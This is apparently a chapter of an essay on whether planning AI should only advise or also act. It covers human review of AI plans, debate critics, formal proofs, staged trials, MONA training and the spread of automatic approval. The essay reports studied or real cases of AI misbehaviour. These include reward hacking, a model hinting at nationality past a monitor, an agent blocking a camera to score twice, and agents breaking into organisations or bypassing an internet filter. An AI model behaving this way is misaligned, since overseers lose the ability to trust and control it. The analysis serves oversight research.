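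These numbers are invented, and the result depends on harmful plans having the wider spread of ratings. If both kinds of plan had the same spread, a higher rating would always be better evidence that a plan was good. Christiano gives a reason to expect something closer to this second case. Someone who tries hard to make a chip that experts will consider useful will normally make a useful one, because making a useless chip that passes their tests is harder.

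I expect him to be right when an honest solution exists and the tests are thorough, but not when the honest solution is expensive and the reviewer sees only a document. The hospital needs surgeons to cut its waits, but careful wording is enough to make a plan look as if it would cut them.

Turner objects to only some choices that involve a rating. If he thinks of five things to do with his brother and picks the one that sounds most fun, he may be slightly wrong, but nothing terrible will happen. The danger comes from searching very hard with a high rating as the only goal.

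Managers can accidentally create a weak form of this pressure when they reject a plan, explain why, and ask for a better version. The tool may remove the defect, or it may remove only the words that revealed it, so that "stop adding patients" becomes "referral management". Managers should still give reasons, because that is how ordinary plans improve. But someone who hasn't seen the earlier versions should read the final one from the beginning, and only then compare it with the original complaint.

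### What happened when people reviewed an AI's plans

In at least one experiment, people could hardly tell flawed plans from correct ones. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), 248 people worked with an AI assistant on six everyday tasks in a simulation. The assistant, based on GPT-3.5, wrote a step-by-step plan for each task and then carried it out. Three of the six plans had flaws.

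About half of the participants could edit the plans. The other 127 only read them and said whether they trusted that carrying out the plan could give a correct result. This table covers those 127, in two groups that differed in whether people could intervene later, while the assistant was working:

| Task | Plan | People who distrusted the plan | Runs that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency | Flawed | 11–20% | 0% |
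| Pay a credit card bill | Flawed | 11–21% | 72–78% |
| Book a TV repair | Flawed | 3–10% | 42–44% |
| Set alarms | Correct | 3–6% | 89–95% |
| Book flights | Correct | 13–16% | 91–98% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | Correct | 19% | 6–23% |

On average, people distrusted about 13% of the flawed plans and about 13% of the correct ones. If they had rejected the plans they distrusted, c and f would have been about equal, and the share of flawed plans among those approved would have been about the same as before the review.

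That comparison is a little unfair to them. The credit card plan was flawed by the researchers' standard, but it usually worked, so people had some reason to trust it. The currency task is the clearest test. The user wanted two transactions, and the plan put both into one step. The assistant could perform only one action per step, so it missed a transaction every time. Participants had learned in a tutorial how steps worked, yet at least 80% trusted the plan. One participant wrote of the plans, "I do not find any space for improvement."

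More people noticed a problem once the assistant had carried out the currency plan and they could see what happened. Even then, only 44% to 48% distrusted the outcome, which was always wrong.

Letting people edit the plans raised the success rate on the currency task from zero to between 10% and 13%. But people also edited plans that had nothing wrong with them, and on the alarm task the success rate fell from 89–95% to 75–82%. The catch-rate formula leaves out the damage reviewers can do by editing a good plan.

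Being able to intervene while the assistant worked helped most with the trip to Japan, raising the success rate from about 5% to about 23%. The plan was correct, but the assistant often chose an itinerary that didn't match the request. No review of the plan could have caught that mistake, because the plan didn't contain it. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh (2026) likewise argue that AI agents require more than a human in the loop. They examine the practices of auditing work afterwards, monitoring it in real time and steering it, all in scientific settings.

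Experience with language models made no clear difference to how well people judged the plans. People who had used automatic assistants more were slightly worse at judging the results.

The experiment doesn't show that hospital managers would approve anything. The participants were online workers who earned an extra five pence for each good plan or correct result, and errors had no other consequences for them. The flaws were mistakes of format or detail. None of the plans was absurd or would have hurt anyone, so the experiment doesn't test whether people would reject such plans, which is where the human-review reply is strongest. On the other hand, each request was only a few sentences long, and the plans were far simpler than one for reorganizing a hospital.

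The managers could measure their own catch rate by taking 40 sound plans, having a colleague add a harmful change to 20 of them, and mixing them all together. If the reviewers reject 18 of the altered plans and four of the others, they match the reviewer in the first calculation. With only 20 altered plans, though, their real catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 68% to 99%. The colleague should include changes that only the clerks or surgeons would recognize, and the people who normally review plans should do the test, with no more time than they usually have. The test will overstate how well they do against a tool that selects plans that reviewers are likely to approve, and it can't include defects the colleague hasn't thought of.

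## Strengthening review with AI critics, formal proof and staged trials

Besides reading the plan, the managers can ask another AI to look for flaws in it. They can also check it against a mathematical model of the hospital, or carry out a small part of it and see what happens.

### AI critics and debate

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed a procedure called debate. Two equally capable AI systems argue for opposite answers to a question, and a person or a weaker AI judges which answer is right. In the simplest version for reviewing a plan, one system defends the plan and the other looks for reasons to reject it.

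A critic is most useful for raising questions nobody thought to ask. If told to find the worst thing about Wentworth's fusion generator, a critic might well have pointed out that the design could be turned into a bomb. A critic may also catch problems that only a specialist would notice.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested debate on little-known scientific and technological topics, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. Participants chose between a true and a false statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. About half began with a false belief about the general topic. The share who chose correctly rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. In another group, a single AI adviser argued for one statement and answered questions, and accuracy stayed at about 50%.

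A rise of 16 points is large, though people still chose the false statement 42% of the time. Small groups did better, choosing correctly 65.3% of the time when the researchers combined members' separate votes and gave more weight to confident ones. In a separate condition, discussing the question after the debate did not help. The managers could therefore write down their verdicts before they meet.

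*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports a similar pattern for claims about COVID-19. Debate raised human accuracy by 6.9%, while one-sided advice lowered it by 1.3%. A planning tool gives one-sided advice when it explains why its own plan is good. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes an earlier experiment in which stronger one-sided advisers made judges less accurate, because the judges agreed with them more often.

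Debate helps weaker AI judges less reliably. In the tests by Carro and colleagues, it raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4% but lowered the accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model, from 72.3% to 47.5%.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, studied when a critic helps. One model solved a programming or logic problem, a critic agreed or disagreed with the solution, and a weaker model judged it. The critic helped in three of five combinations of models. In those three, judges accepted wrong solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often and rejected right ones about as often as before.

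A gain of eight points would raise the reviewer's catch rate from 90% to 98%. Her review would then divide the odds of a harmful plan by 40 instead of 8. Nobody has shown that critics produce a gain that large for a reviewer who is already so good, or for plans for hospitals.

The critic helped only if it was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and only if the judge checked its claims. In one of the failed combinations, the judge without a critic worked through the problem itself in 67% to 82% of the correct verdicts that the researchers examined. With a critic, this fell to 16% to 31%, because the judge summarized the criticism instead of testing it. People could easily do the same and read a plan less carefully because a critic has already looked at it.

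Almost all of the benefit came from the critic's first statement, and further rounds of argument made no measurable difference. One good critique that somebody checks is probably more useful to the hospital than a long debate.

Debate can also help during training, when a system learns to produce answers that a judge will accept. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Google DeepMind model on mathematics problems, using a weaker model as the judge. Without a critic, the judge's scores kept rising while the answers became less accurate. When they added a critic that was rewarded more when the model solving the problems was rewarded less, accuracy peaked at 74.7% instead of 72.6% and declined much less afterwards.

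In early runs the critic won almost every time by writing long critiques that swayed the judge. The researchers stopped this by limiting critiques to 150 words, although a short limit can also cut off a useful explanation. They think fooling the judge is probably the default result of this training unless developers restrict the players. A long list of objections is therefore weak evidence against a plan.

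### Critics with the same blind spots

If a reviewer misses 10 of 100 harmful plans, a critic that catches 60% of harmful plans independently of her would flag about six of those ten. But the planner and the critic may have learned from much the same text. If that text rarely mentions the people a hospital turns away, both may overlook them, and the critic could flag none of the ten.

Language models make many of the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked among the wrong options at random. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. *Great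 Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also reports that as models become more capable, their mistakes become more similar.

Two models that overlook the same flaw will approve the same bad plan without colluding. This problem remains even if, as Drexler argues, collusion among AI oracles is fragile and easy to disrupt.

Using the same model as planner and critic could make this worse. *AudioProcessBench* (2026) found that, on audio reasoning tasks, some of the best critics were worse at finding errors in their own reasoning than in other models'. The problem may be smaller where a computer can check the answer. *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision* (2026) found little or no sign that the four models it tested resisted machine-verified corrections to their own drafts.

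Adding a reviewer model from another developer may help catch more errors. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 programs and documents written by one model. Two reviews by fresh copies of that model caught 42.7% of the errors, while one such review plus one by a different model caught more, but still only 56.7%. The study is small, and two reviews by the strongest outside model did not do significantly worse than the mixed pair, so the gain may have come from using a better reviewer rather than a different one.

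### Checking a plan against a model

Someone still has to judge whether a critic's objection is right. A computer can check a formal proof, but proving something about a plan takes more preparation than proving a theorem. It requires a specification of exactly what the plan must achieve and avoid, and a world model that describes how the hospital responds to each action. The proof then shows that the plan meets the specification in the world model.

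Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, describes a research program of this kind at ARIA, a British government agency. Advanced AI would help human experts write the world model and the specification. It would also search for the proof, and a separate program, itself formally verified, would check it. The result would be a guarantee of this form:

probability of an unsafe outcome ≤ p, for every starting condition in a stated range.

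Simulation is easier but covers only the cases people run. If 1,000 simulated years produce no disaster, the true rate could still be about 0.3% a year.

A small version for the hospital takes only a few lines. Let a be the number of new referrals a month and r the number of operations. After a year, the list contains 6,000 + 12a − 12r people, and their average remaining wait is that number divided by 2r. The average is three months or less if

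r ≥ (6,000 + 12a) / 18.

The hospital needs 700 operations a month to handle 550 referrals a month. This proves that 700 operations are enough for any number of referrals up to 550, so nobody has to check each number separately.

A model can also reveal defects that are spread across a plan. Suppose each of the forty small administrative changes loses 5% of referrals. Together they leave only 0.95⁴⁰, or 13%, so about 64 of every 500 patients reach the list. Simple arithmetic is enough to show this, but only if somebody has put the 5% into the model.

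A proof doesn't correct a badly posed question, as the misstated Erdős problems showed. If the specification covers only the average wait on the list, there is a short, valid proof that closing the list meets it.

Even after the managers repair the specification, the model may still be wrong. The formula assumes that the number of referrals doesn't depend on the wait, but doctors may refer more people when the wait is short. If referrals rise to 600 a month, 700 operations leave 4,800 people on the list with an average wait of 3.4 months. The hospital then misses its target even though the proof contains no mistake.

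Dalrymple calls the mathematical models the "root of trust" and requires teams of people to audit them, so the modeling language has to be readable. An audit is worth the trouble if the hospital can use the same model to check many plans. But the method suits an electricity grid, one of his proposed applications, better than a hospital, because engineers already have good equations for the grid and nobody has one for how angry surgeons behave.

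### Carrying out part of the plan

A staged trial can reveal errors in the model, because the real hospital supplies the results. The managers could run one like this:

1. Before starting, they write down what the plan predicts for particular dates.
2. They choose a part that they can undo, such as one department for three months.
3. They decide how large a difference from the predictions would make them stop.
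4. They carry out that part, compare the results, and then continue or undo it.

Suppose the department normally gets 50 referrals a month. Over three months it should get about 150, and chance will usually move that total by no more than 25. If the forty changes cut referrals to 13% of normal, only about 19 patients will get through, far too few to put down to chance. A fall of 5% would leave about 142, and the managers couldn't tell that from an ordinary quarter.

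They also have to ask the doctors how many patients they tried to refer. Tracking only the average wait on the list would make the forty changes look like a great success.

Staged trials also raise again Armstrong's worry that a search may favor plans people will keep following. In *Tools versus agents*, he imagines a plan to kill everyone, one named person at a time. An agent could start carrying it out, but people following a tool's instructions would stop after the first few deaths. A tool that foresaw this would not propose the plan, because it would achieve nothing. It would propose only plans that people can't stop, or won't want to stop until it is too late.

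Suppose one plan is worth 100 points if the hospital completes it and nothing otherwise, and the staff have an 80% chance of stopping it. Its expected score is 20, so a plan worth 60 that nobody will stop beats it. The reason nobody stops the second plan may be that it is good, but it may also be that its harm appears only after two years or that it begins with a ten-year contract. Its score is the same in each case.

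A search is under pressure to choose plans that are hard to stop only if it predicts whether people will finish them. Karnofsky's loop predicts what would happen if somebody carried out the plan, which creates no such pressure, though the loop can still return a hard-to-stop plan by accident.

Either way, the managers should put irreversible steps as late as possible. Before each one, they should ask what they would have seen by now if the plan were harmful. If they would have seen nothing unusual, the trial is no evidence against that harm. The inventor of the fusion generator could run it in his garage for years without a problem and still not learn what strangers might do with the design once he took the irreversible step of publishing it.

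Armstrong also expected the highest-scoring plans to bring people back to the tool for more advice. Staged trials bring people back by design, so the managers, not the tool, should compare the results with the predictions.

### Rewarding foresight instead of results

Developers might want to train a planning system on the results of each stage. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an early action gets credit for later rewards, so a system can learn to take early steps that make later results look good. For example, it might persuade the hospital to change how it counts patients and then do very well on the new count.

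Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose a training method that removes this incentive. The name stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, where myopic means short-sighted. At each step the two methods train the system to maximize different things:

- ordinary reinforcement learning: reward for this step + expected rewards from later steps
- MONA: reward for this step + the overseer's approval

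The approval is the overseer's estimate of how useful the step will be, and it doesn't depend on what happens afterwards. The system can still learn to follow a long plan, but only through steps the overseer expects to help. It gains nothing by preparing a trick for later, even if the overseer would never notice it.

The Google DeepMind team compared the two methods on three artificial tasks. In the first, a language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. Ordinary training taught it to write correct but very simple tests, which its programs passed easily. With MONA, the model earned a lower measured reward, but its programs did better on a separate set of thorough tests.

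In the second task, a model rewrote loan applications to leave out the applicant's nationality, then decided each loan from the rewritten text. The researchers had built the data so that nationality predicted the right decision perfectly, and a monitor penalized any mention of it. The model trained in the ordinary way learned to hint at nationality through its tone. It described a Welsh teacher's finances favorably and made the same finances sound worrying when the teacher was English. The MONA model scored about as well as possible without knowing the nationality, and changing the nationality didn't affect its decisions.

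In the third task, an agent on a simple grid had to push one box into a hole in view of a camera. An agent that planned far enough ahead blocked the camera with a box and then pushed both boxes into the hole to collect the reward twice. The MONA agent pushed in only one box, as intended.

MONA reduces performance, because the system won't learn a good step if the overseer can't see why it is good. Farquhar and colleagues think that Move 37 would have been difficult or impossible to learn this way. They don't recommend the method for current systems, whose mistakes people can usually still detect and correct.

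MONA also can't prevent cheating within a single step. In the programming task, the model could have written a program that looked up the expected answer to each test. MONA also doesn't work if the approval depends on results in a hidden way. When the researchers based approval in the loan task on the decisions of a fixed copy of the model, the hints about nationality came back.

This suggests that the hospital's managers should use the trial results to decide whether to stop a plan, but should be wary of using them to choose one. If they keep asking the tool for new plans until one passes its three-month trial, they are selecting for plans that look good after three months.

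### Applying the aids to the hospital plan

Suppose the tool answers the managers' improved question by recommending that the hospital operate at weekends to reach 700 operations a month, do the quickest operations first, and make the forty changes to its referral paperwork. According to the tool, the paperwork changes will remove duplicate referrals.

The managers could give the plan to a capable model from another developer and ask for its most serious objection in 150 words, with a way to check it. The objection might be that some patients may never reach the list because their doctors don't resubmit incomplete forms. The managers could then pull 100 returned forms from last year and count how many the doctors resubmitted. If 30 weren't resubmitted, the managers should drop the forty changes.

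The formula shows that 700 operations a month are enough for up to 550 referrals. It doesn't cover the order of the operations, so the managers need a simulation that follows individual patients. The simulation would show that a hip patient who has already waited eleven months can pass the twelve-month limit within weeks if quicker cases keep going first. The managers could then reserve some operating time for long operations and run the simulation again.

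That leaves weekend operations, which one department can try for three months with voluntary overtime. The managers would record operations, attempted referrals, waits for long operations and staff sick leave. If the trial goes well, the next step might be a five-year contract with an outside team of anesthetists, which the hospital can't easily undo. Three months is too short to find out whether tired surgeons will start to leave, so the managers should ask for a one-year contract first.

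## Deciding whether the tool may carry out its own plan: the economic pressure

Once weekend operations begin, the tool proposes which patients to call in, which room each surgeon should use and what to do when someone cancels. A clerk approves each proposal before it is carried out. After two months of approving nearly all of them, the clerk asks why the tool can't make the bookings itself.

That would replace "report" with "execute" in the last line of Karnofsky's loop. The clerk's argument is sensible, and many programmers who faced the same choice have already made the change.

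### What a review is worth

Suppose one proposal in 1,000 would cost the hospital 10,000 dollars, so the expected loss is 10 dollars per proposal. A clerk who catches 90% of the bad ones saves the hospital an average of 9 dollars per review. If each review takes ten minutes and her time costs 90 dollars an hour, a review costs 15 dollars. The hospital therefore saves an average of 6 dollars per proposal by skipping the review.

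In general, a review pays for itself if

c × p × L > t × w,

where c is the catch rate, p is the chance that the proposal is harmful, L is the loss, t is the time the review takes and w is the hourly cost of the reviewer. This clerk would have to finish in under six minutes.

The case for reviewing gets weaker as the tool gets better. If only one proposal in 10,000 is harmful, a review is worth 90 cents, which pays for 36 seconds of the clerk's time. But a tool that doesn't wait for review can also make far more changes. If one change in 1,000 is harmful, a department that makes ten changes a month can expect a harmful one about every eight years, but a department that makes 1,000 a month can expect one every month.

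The calculation also leaves out losses that fall on other people. If each bad proposal costs patients another 20,000 dollars, a review prevents 27 dollars of harm, well above its 15-dollar cost, but the hospital's accounts still show only 9 dollars of that benefit. In the plan to close the waiting list, nearly all the harm falls on people the hospital never treats, so a manager who followed this calculation would spend no time on protecting them.

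Yudkowsky had a similar trade-off in mind in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’*, where he listed software that acts without human approval. Computers reallocate memory and cars change their fuel mix automatically. Factories use robots rather than bracelets with blinking lights that tell workers how to move. He thought human advice usually costs too much or adds too little. He argued that people overlook this because they notice only the small part of software that interacts with them.

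He was right that most software acts without human approval, but these programs choose from a very narrow range of actions. A chess program can choose only legal moves, and the fuel controller can only adjust the fuel supply. Such programs work well without approval, but this is weak evidence that a tool able to consider any way of shortening a waiting list would too.

### Speed and labor

Gwern's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* makes the fullest case that people will let their tools act. The first half of the argument is economic and relies on Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering. If one step takes a fraction f of the total time, speeding up all the other steps can make the whole process at most 1/f times as fast.

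Suppose the tool takes ten minutes to write a proposal and the clerk takes ten minutes to review it. Removing the clerk would make the process twice as fast, cutting it from 20 minutes to 10. If a better tool writes the proposal in one minute, removing her would make the process 11 times as fast, cutting it from 11 minutes to one. So as the tool gets faster, removing the reviewer looks more worthwhile, even though she works as fast as before.

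Gwern's example is high-frequency trading, where a person who accounted for half the delay would keep the system from ever running more than twice as fast. A firm could not accept that limit and stay profitable, so when a program goes wrong, people may not work out the problem before the losses mount. For this reason, Gwern finds the disaster at the trading firm Knight Capital not too surprising. Labor can also be scarce at any price. The US Air Force struggled to hire and keep enough pilots to oversee its drones, and Gwern saw signs that the pressure of operations was leading the overseers to approve actions without properly checking them.

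People may also make the results worse. In "advanced chess", a person and a chess program play as a team. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to check for blunders. Later, the players mostly picked among moves that several programs suggested. Gwern writes that by around 2007, teams increasingly lost because of human mistakes, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square.

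The chess example is less worrying for the clerk than it looks. A chess program has an exact definition of winning, so a human who overrules a stronger program is usually wrong. The hospital's scoring rule is incomplete, and when the clerk overrules the tool she may be accounting for something the rule leaves out. Anyone who judged her corrections by the score would see them as errors.

### Plans that can't be written in advance

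The clerk could also try to avoid daily approvals by having the tool write one plan for the next three months and approving it once. This fails because the three months could go in too many different ways. Suppose each week can go in one of five ways: everything is normal, a surgeon is ill, several patients cancel, an emergency takes a room, or some equipment breaks. Over 12 weeks there are 5¹², or about 244 million, possible sequences. No plan can list a response to each, and nobody could read one that did.

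A plan can cover many cases with a simple rule, such as "if a surgeon is ill, call the next one on the rota". Rules like this are enough for a lot of hospital work, but not for chess, where no list of instructions prepared before the game will let a beginner beat a strong player by playing normally. For situations the rules don't cover, the plan needs a step where somebody looks at what has happened and decides again.

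That somebody might be the clerk or the AI. *Tools want to become agents* points out that the best plan makes the most effective use of everything its user controls, including the AI itself. So if the managers ask for the cheapest way to run weekend operations, the tool may well answer "give this program access to the booking system". A manager who approves that plan hasn't reviewed the decisions that matter, because the program hasn't made them yet.

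The pressure to let a tool carry out its own plan depends heavily on how soon somebody must decide. Most of the hospital's surprises leave a few hours to respond, which is plenty of time for a clerk to read a proposal. A trading program has only a few microseconds to act, too little time for a person to review its plan.

### Learning by acting

Gwern also argues that AIs that act will be more intelligent. An AI that only studies a fixed set of records can't collect the information it lacks. Suppose a program has to find how many referrals a week, between 0 and 100, a clinic can handle without falling behind. To locate that limit to within one referral, it needs on the order of 100 results if the numbers are chosen at random, but only seven if it can choose which number to try next, because it can then halve the range each time.

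Records also lack some of the examples a program most needs. Experts avoid catastrophic mistakes, so a program trained on what experts did has no examples of them and may behave bizarrely in an unfamiliar situation. Some skills rarely appear by chance. Random robot-arm movements may not include a single successful grip, and a program that can't try out its own best guess would then have no success to learn from. AlphaGo began by predicting moves from human games, but it became superhuman only by playing against itself.

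Gwern also offers a short proof that the best possible agent does at least as well as the best possible tool. An agent can always choose not to act, so it can match the tool as long as it has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help. The proof is sound, but it covers only performance on the stated objective. If that objective leaves out the people turned away, a more effective agent closes the list more thoroughly.

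An AI can also learn by acting without being allowed to act once it is in use. AlphaGo's practice games affected nothing outside the computer, and the finished program could just as well have shown its moves to a person. Most of Gwern's other examples are similarly harmless choices, such as which part of a picture to examine or which training example to study next. They explain why developers train AIs by letting them act, but a hospital can buy an AI trained that way and still keep it out of the booking system. To learn by acting in the hospital itself, the AI would have to try things on patients. No hospital's records show what happens after a year with the list closed, and an agent that closed it to find out would seriously harm patients.

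The economic half of the argument is therefore the one that bears on the clerk's request.

### From suggestions to automatic approval

Early coding assistants completed the line a programmer was typing, and the programmer accepted or ignored each suggestion. *The third era of AI software development*, by the code editor company Cursor, describes the later move to agents. At first, these agents usually asked before doing anything that might matter. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, required approval for each action unless the user changed the settings.

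According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), new users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of their sessions, while users who had reached 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for newer users.

Anthropic interprets this as people shifting from approving each step to watching and intervening. That is plausible, and it may be a better use of their time. But an interruption comes after the agent has started acting, so it works only if people are watching and can undo what the agent did. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest stretches of uninterrupted work (the 99.9th percentile) grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes, and few people watch a screen closely for that long. The typical stretch was still only about 45 seconds.

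OpenAI has given a second AI the job of approving actions by its coding agent, Codex. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) illustrate this with 10,000 Codex actions in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside a sandbox, where the agent has limited permissions, and needed no approval. A person would previously have had to approve the other 720. The second AI approved 713 of them and refused seven. After four of the refusals, Codex found a safer way to continue, so it stopped to ask a person only three times. By April 2026, this mode handled most of the text that the Codex desktop app processed inside OpenAI.

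In August 2026 Anthropic made automatic approval the default for most of its individual and team subscribers, and in October it announced the same change for most of its other Claude apps. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) justifies the change mainly on the grounds that manual approval wasn't working. Users approved 97% of the agent's permission requests, and a quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips the requests.

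The company then hired 1,053 professional testers who believed they were joining an ordinary coding study. Partway through, it replaced the text of one request with a plainly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's automatic check refused the same commands 89% of the time.

With a catch rate of 13.6%, reviewing the hospital's average proposal would be worth $1.36 instead of $9, so it isn't surprising that people stop reading the proposals.

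These are the company's figures about its own product, and the testers had no stake in the code they were protecting, so people working on their own projects may be more careful. Anthropic also reports that business users of automatic approval produced about 25% more pull requests, which are sets of proposed changes to a program. But those users chose the setting, and the busiest programmers may have been the most likely to choose it. Even so, a company that sees a 25% gain and a check that outperforms its staff has little reason to return to manual approval.

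### A company that doubled its output

A colleague normally reads a pull request before it is merged, so programming has a second point at which a person can reject a change. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines what happened to this review at a software company, following 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told the engineers to merge twice as many pull requests each within twelve months, with the help of AI.

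| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests a month per active developer | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Share on which a reviewer wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Share with an automated review | 19% | 84% |

The company reached its target after ten months. The researchers' main estimate is that AI made each developer about 1.5 times as productive by this measure, and the rest of the increase reflects changes across the whole company.

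The number of pull requests roughly tripled while the number of reviewers grew by only half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to read. To keep up, the typical reviewer approved about twice as many as before without comment, while still commenting on about three a month.

The target counted merged pull requests but not how carefully anyone had read them, and careful reading declined, although nobody had set a target for less human review. This is a mild case of the hospital's problem with the average wait, except that here people did the optimizing.

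It's unclear whether this did any harm. Developers didn't later reverse a larger share of changes, and AI-written pull requests weren't followed by unusually many bug fixes. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but warn that these measures don't capture defects, incidents or how hard the code will be to maintain. The human reading may have added little if the automated reviewers were good enough, but if they weren't, the company might not find out for years.

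Other data on programming show the same trend, with some complications. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organizations that work on AI. People other than the author reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI. For developers who run fleets of agents, the rate was below 30%. But these developers' rate was only about 50% in early 2024, before they had agents, so part of the gap is due to who they are. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most AI-assisted pull requests in open-source projects closed without explicit review. Those from contributors with little stake in the code got through faster, and with less scrutiny, than those from core members.

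### Where advice has stayed advice

Letting an AI act is unusually easy in programming, because developers can test a change on a copy of the program and reverse it if it fails. In the sample that Anthropic examined, nearly half of the actions by Claude-based agents were for software engineering, and only 0.8% of all actions appeared to be irreversible. An AI classified the actions, and it could see only part of what each agent was doing.

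Elsewhere agents are spreading more slowly. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports on a McKinsey survey in which 40% of large organizations were scaling up their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. Among smaller ones the figure stayed at 22%. In the same survey, 12% of respondents reported scaling agents in IT, 10% in software engineering and 3% in manufacturing (IDM, *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype*). Chatbots were still far more common, at 47% (ITPro, *A striking finding this year is the gap between individual gains*). The survey doesn't show how many of the agents act without approval.

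People also still make many important decisions themselves. In 2026 Anthropic let outside researchers analyze roughly 250,000 conversations with Claude, and a Stanford group found that over half involved tasks that affect other people or are hard to undo. Conversations were most likely to involve such tasks when people wanted professional guidance, especially on legal or financial questions. Yet people set the direction themselves in nearly three quarters of all the conversations, and they usually adapted what Claude wrote instead of using it unchanged.

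The cost of a review explains much of this. Suppose someone asks for advice on a contract, and there is a 1% chance of a mistake that would cost her $100,000. If she would catch 90% of such mistakes, a careful review is worth $900, or ten hours at $90 an hour. She reads the answer because she would bear that large loss herself.

### Pressures against letting the tool act

Liability can make other people's losses count in the same way. If the hospital had to compensate patients in full for the 20,000 dollars, each review would be worth 27 dollars to it. If only half the injured patients claimed, a review would still be worth 18 dollars, more than the 15 it costs. To claim, patients must be able to find out what happened and prove it, which is hard for someone who never got onto the list.

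Regulators can instead require a person to approve certain decisions. This keeps the clerk in her job whether or not her review is useful, but it doesn't ensure that she reads what she approves. A hospital that has to pay for her signature but gains nothing from her review will want her to sign as quickly as possible.

Companies also worry about many failures happening at once. Suppose a group of hospitals uses the same tool in 1,000 departments, each with a 0.1% chance of losing 10,000 dollars. The expected loss is 10,000 dollars whether the departments fail separately or together. But if a shared flaw makes them all fail together, the group loses 10 million dollars at once, so it may be willing to pay for reviews that cost more than the losses they prevent on average. Gwern accepts that such fears and legal regulation may slow or even stop the adoption of agents, but expects the economic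 pressure to remain.

Developers paused some of their training and testing in 2026 after agents did things that nobody had authorized. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) that OpenAI had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. Anthropic, whose models had broken into three organizations during badly configured tests, reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had paused external tests of hacking skills and suspended its riskier training tasks for several weeks.

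In September, an OpenAI agent got past a filter on its internet access during training and asked an outside chatbot questions. According to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), the company stopped that run and said it would pause all other training, testing and use of its most capable models that involved tools. A language model without tools can only answer, so for a while OpenAI was prepared to treat its best models as oracles. It then shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorized limits in internal tests, as Reuters relayed in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

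So a bad enough incident can outweigh the economic pressure, at least for a few weeks and for the newest models. The incident had much less effect on the settings of products already in use. Anthropic made automatic approval the default for coding in August and extended it to most of its apps in October, after the September pause.

### Karnofsky's forecast

In 2012 Karnofsky argued that a tool AI was possible. He also thought it "ought to be our default picture of how AGI will work", because all the software he knew of either worked as a tool or could easily do so.

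He was right that the same system can stop at a plan or carry it out, depending on a setting. He was also right about the first widely used general-purpose AI systems, which were chatbots. Many people who worried about AI in 2012 imagined systems that would act from the start.

He was wrong about where the setting would stay, at least in programming. Users turned off the approvals when they had the choice, and then developers turned them off by default. Tallinn's 2011 suggestion that turning a tool into an agent would be a trivial extension proved a better guide. Companies build agents because "it makes business sense" and their users want them, according to If Anyone Builds It's *Aren’t AIs just tools?*. Outside programming, it is too early to say. By Gwern's account, Drexler expected narrow tools to eventually win out economically, and a survey in which chatbots are more than twice as common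 as agents doesn't rule that out.

The failure of the forecast doesn't refute Karnofsky's advice. If tools are safer for some tasks, people can still choose them for those tasks, but they will have to bear the economic cost and can't count on getting tools by default.

### Approval that makes a difference

Keeping the clerk's approval is worth paying for only if it can change what happens. A high approval rate doesn't show whether it can. Most of the commands that coding agents ask about are harmless, as Anthropic points out, so someone who approves 97% of them could be reviewing them well.

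The planted command is a much better test. Suppose people refuse 13.6% of dangerous requests and 3% of harmless ones. By the earlier formula for review, their approval multiplies the odds that a request is dangerous by 0.864/0.97, or 0.89. Approval by an attentive reviewer with a 90% catch rate divided those odds by eight. Approval that lowers the odds by only 11% is close to a formality, and it may be worse than no approval if it leads others to believe somebody has checked.

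The same users rejected 39% of the whole plans the agent showed them, compared with 3% of its single requests. A plan describes what the agent is trying to do before the user has committed to anything, whereas a single request arrives in the middle of the work and its purpose may not be obvious. The 39% shows that users were willing to reject plans, but not that they rejected the right ones, since the online workers described earlier distrusted good and bad plans about equally often.

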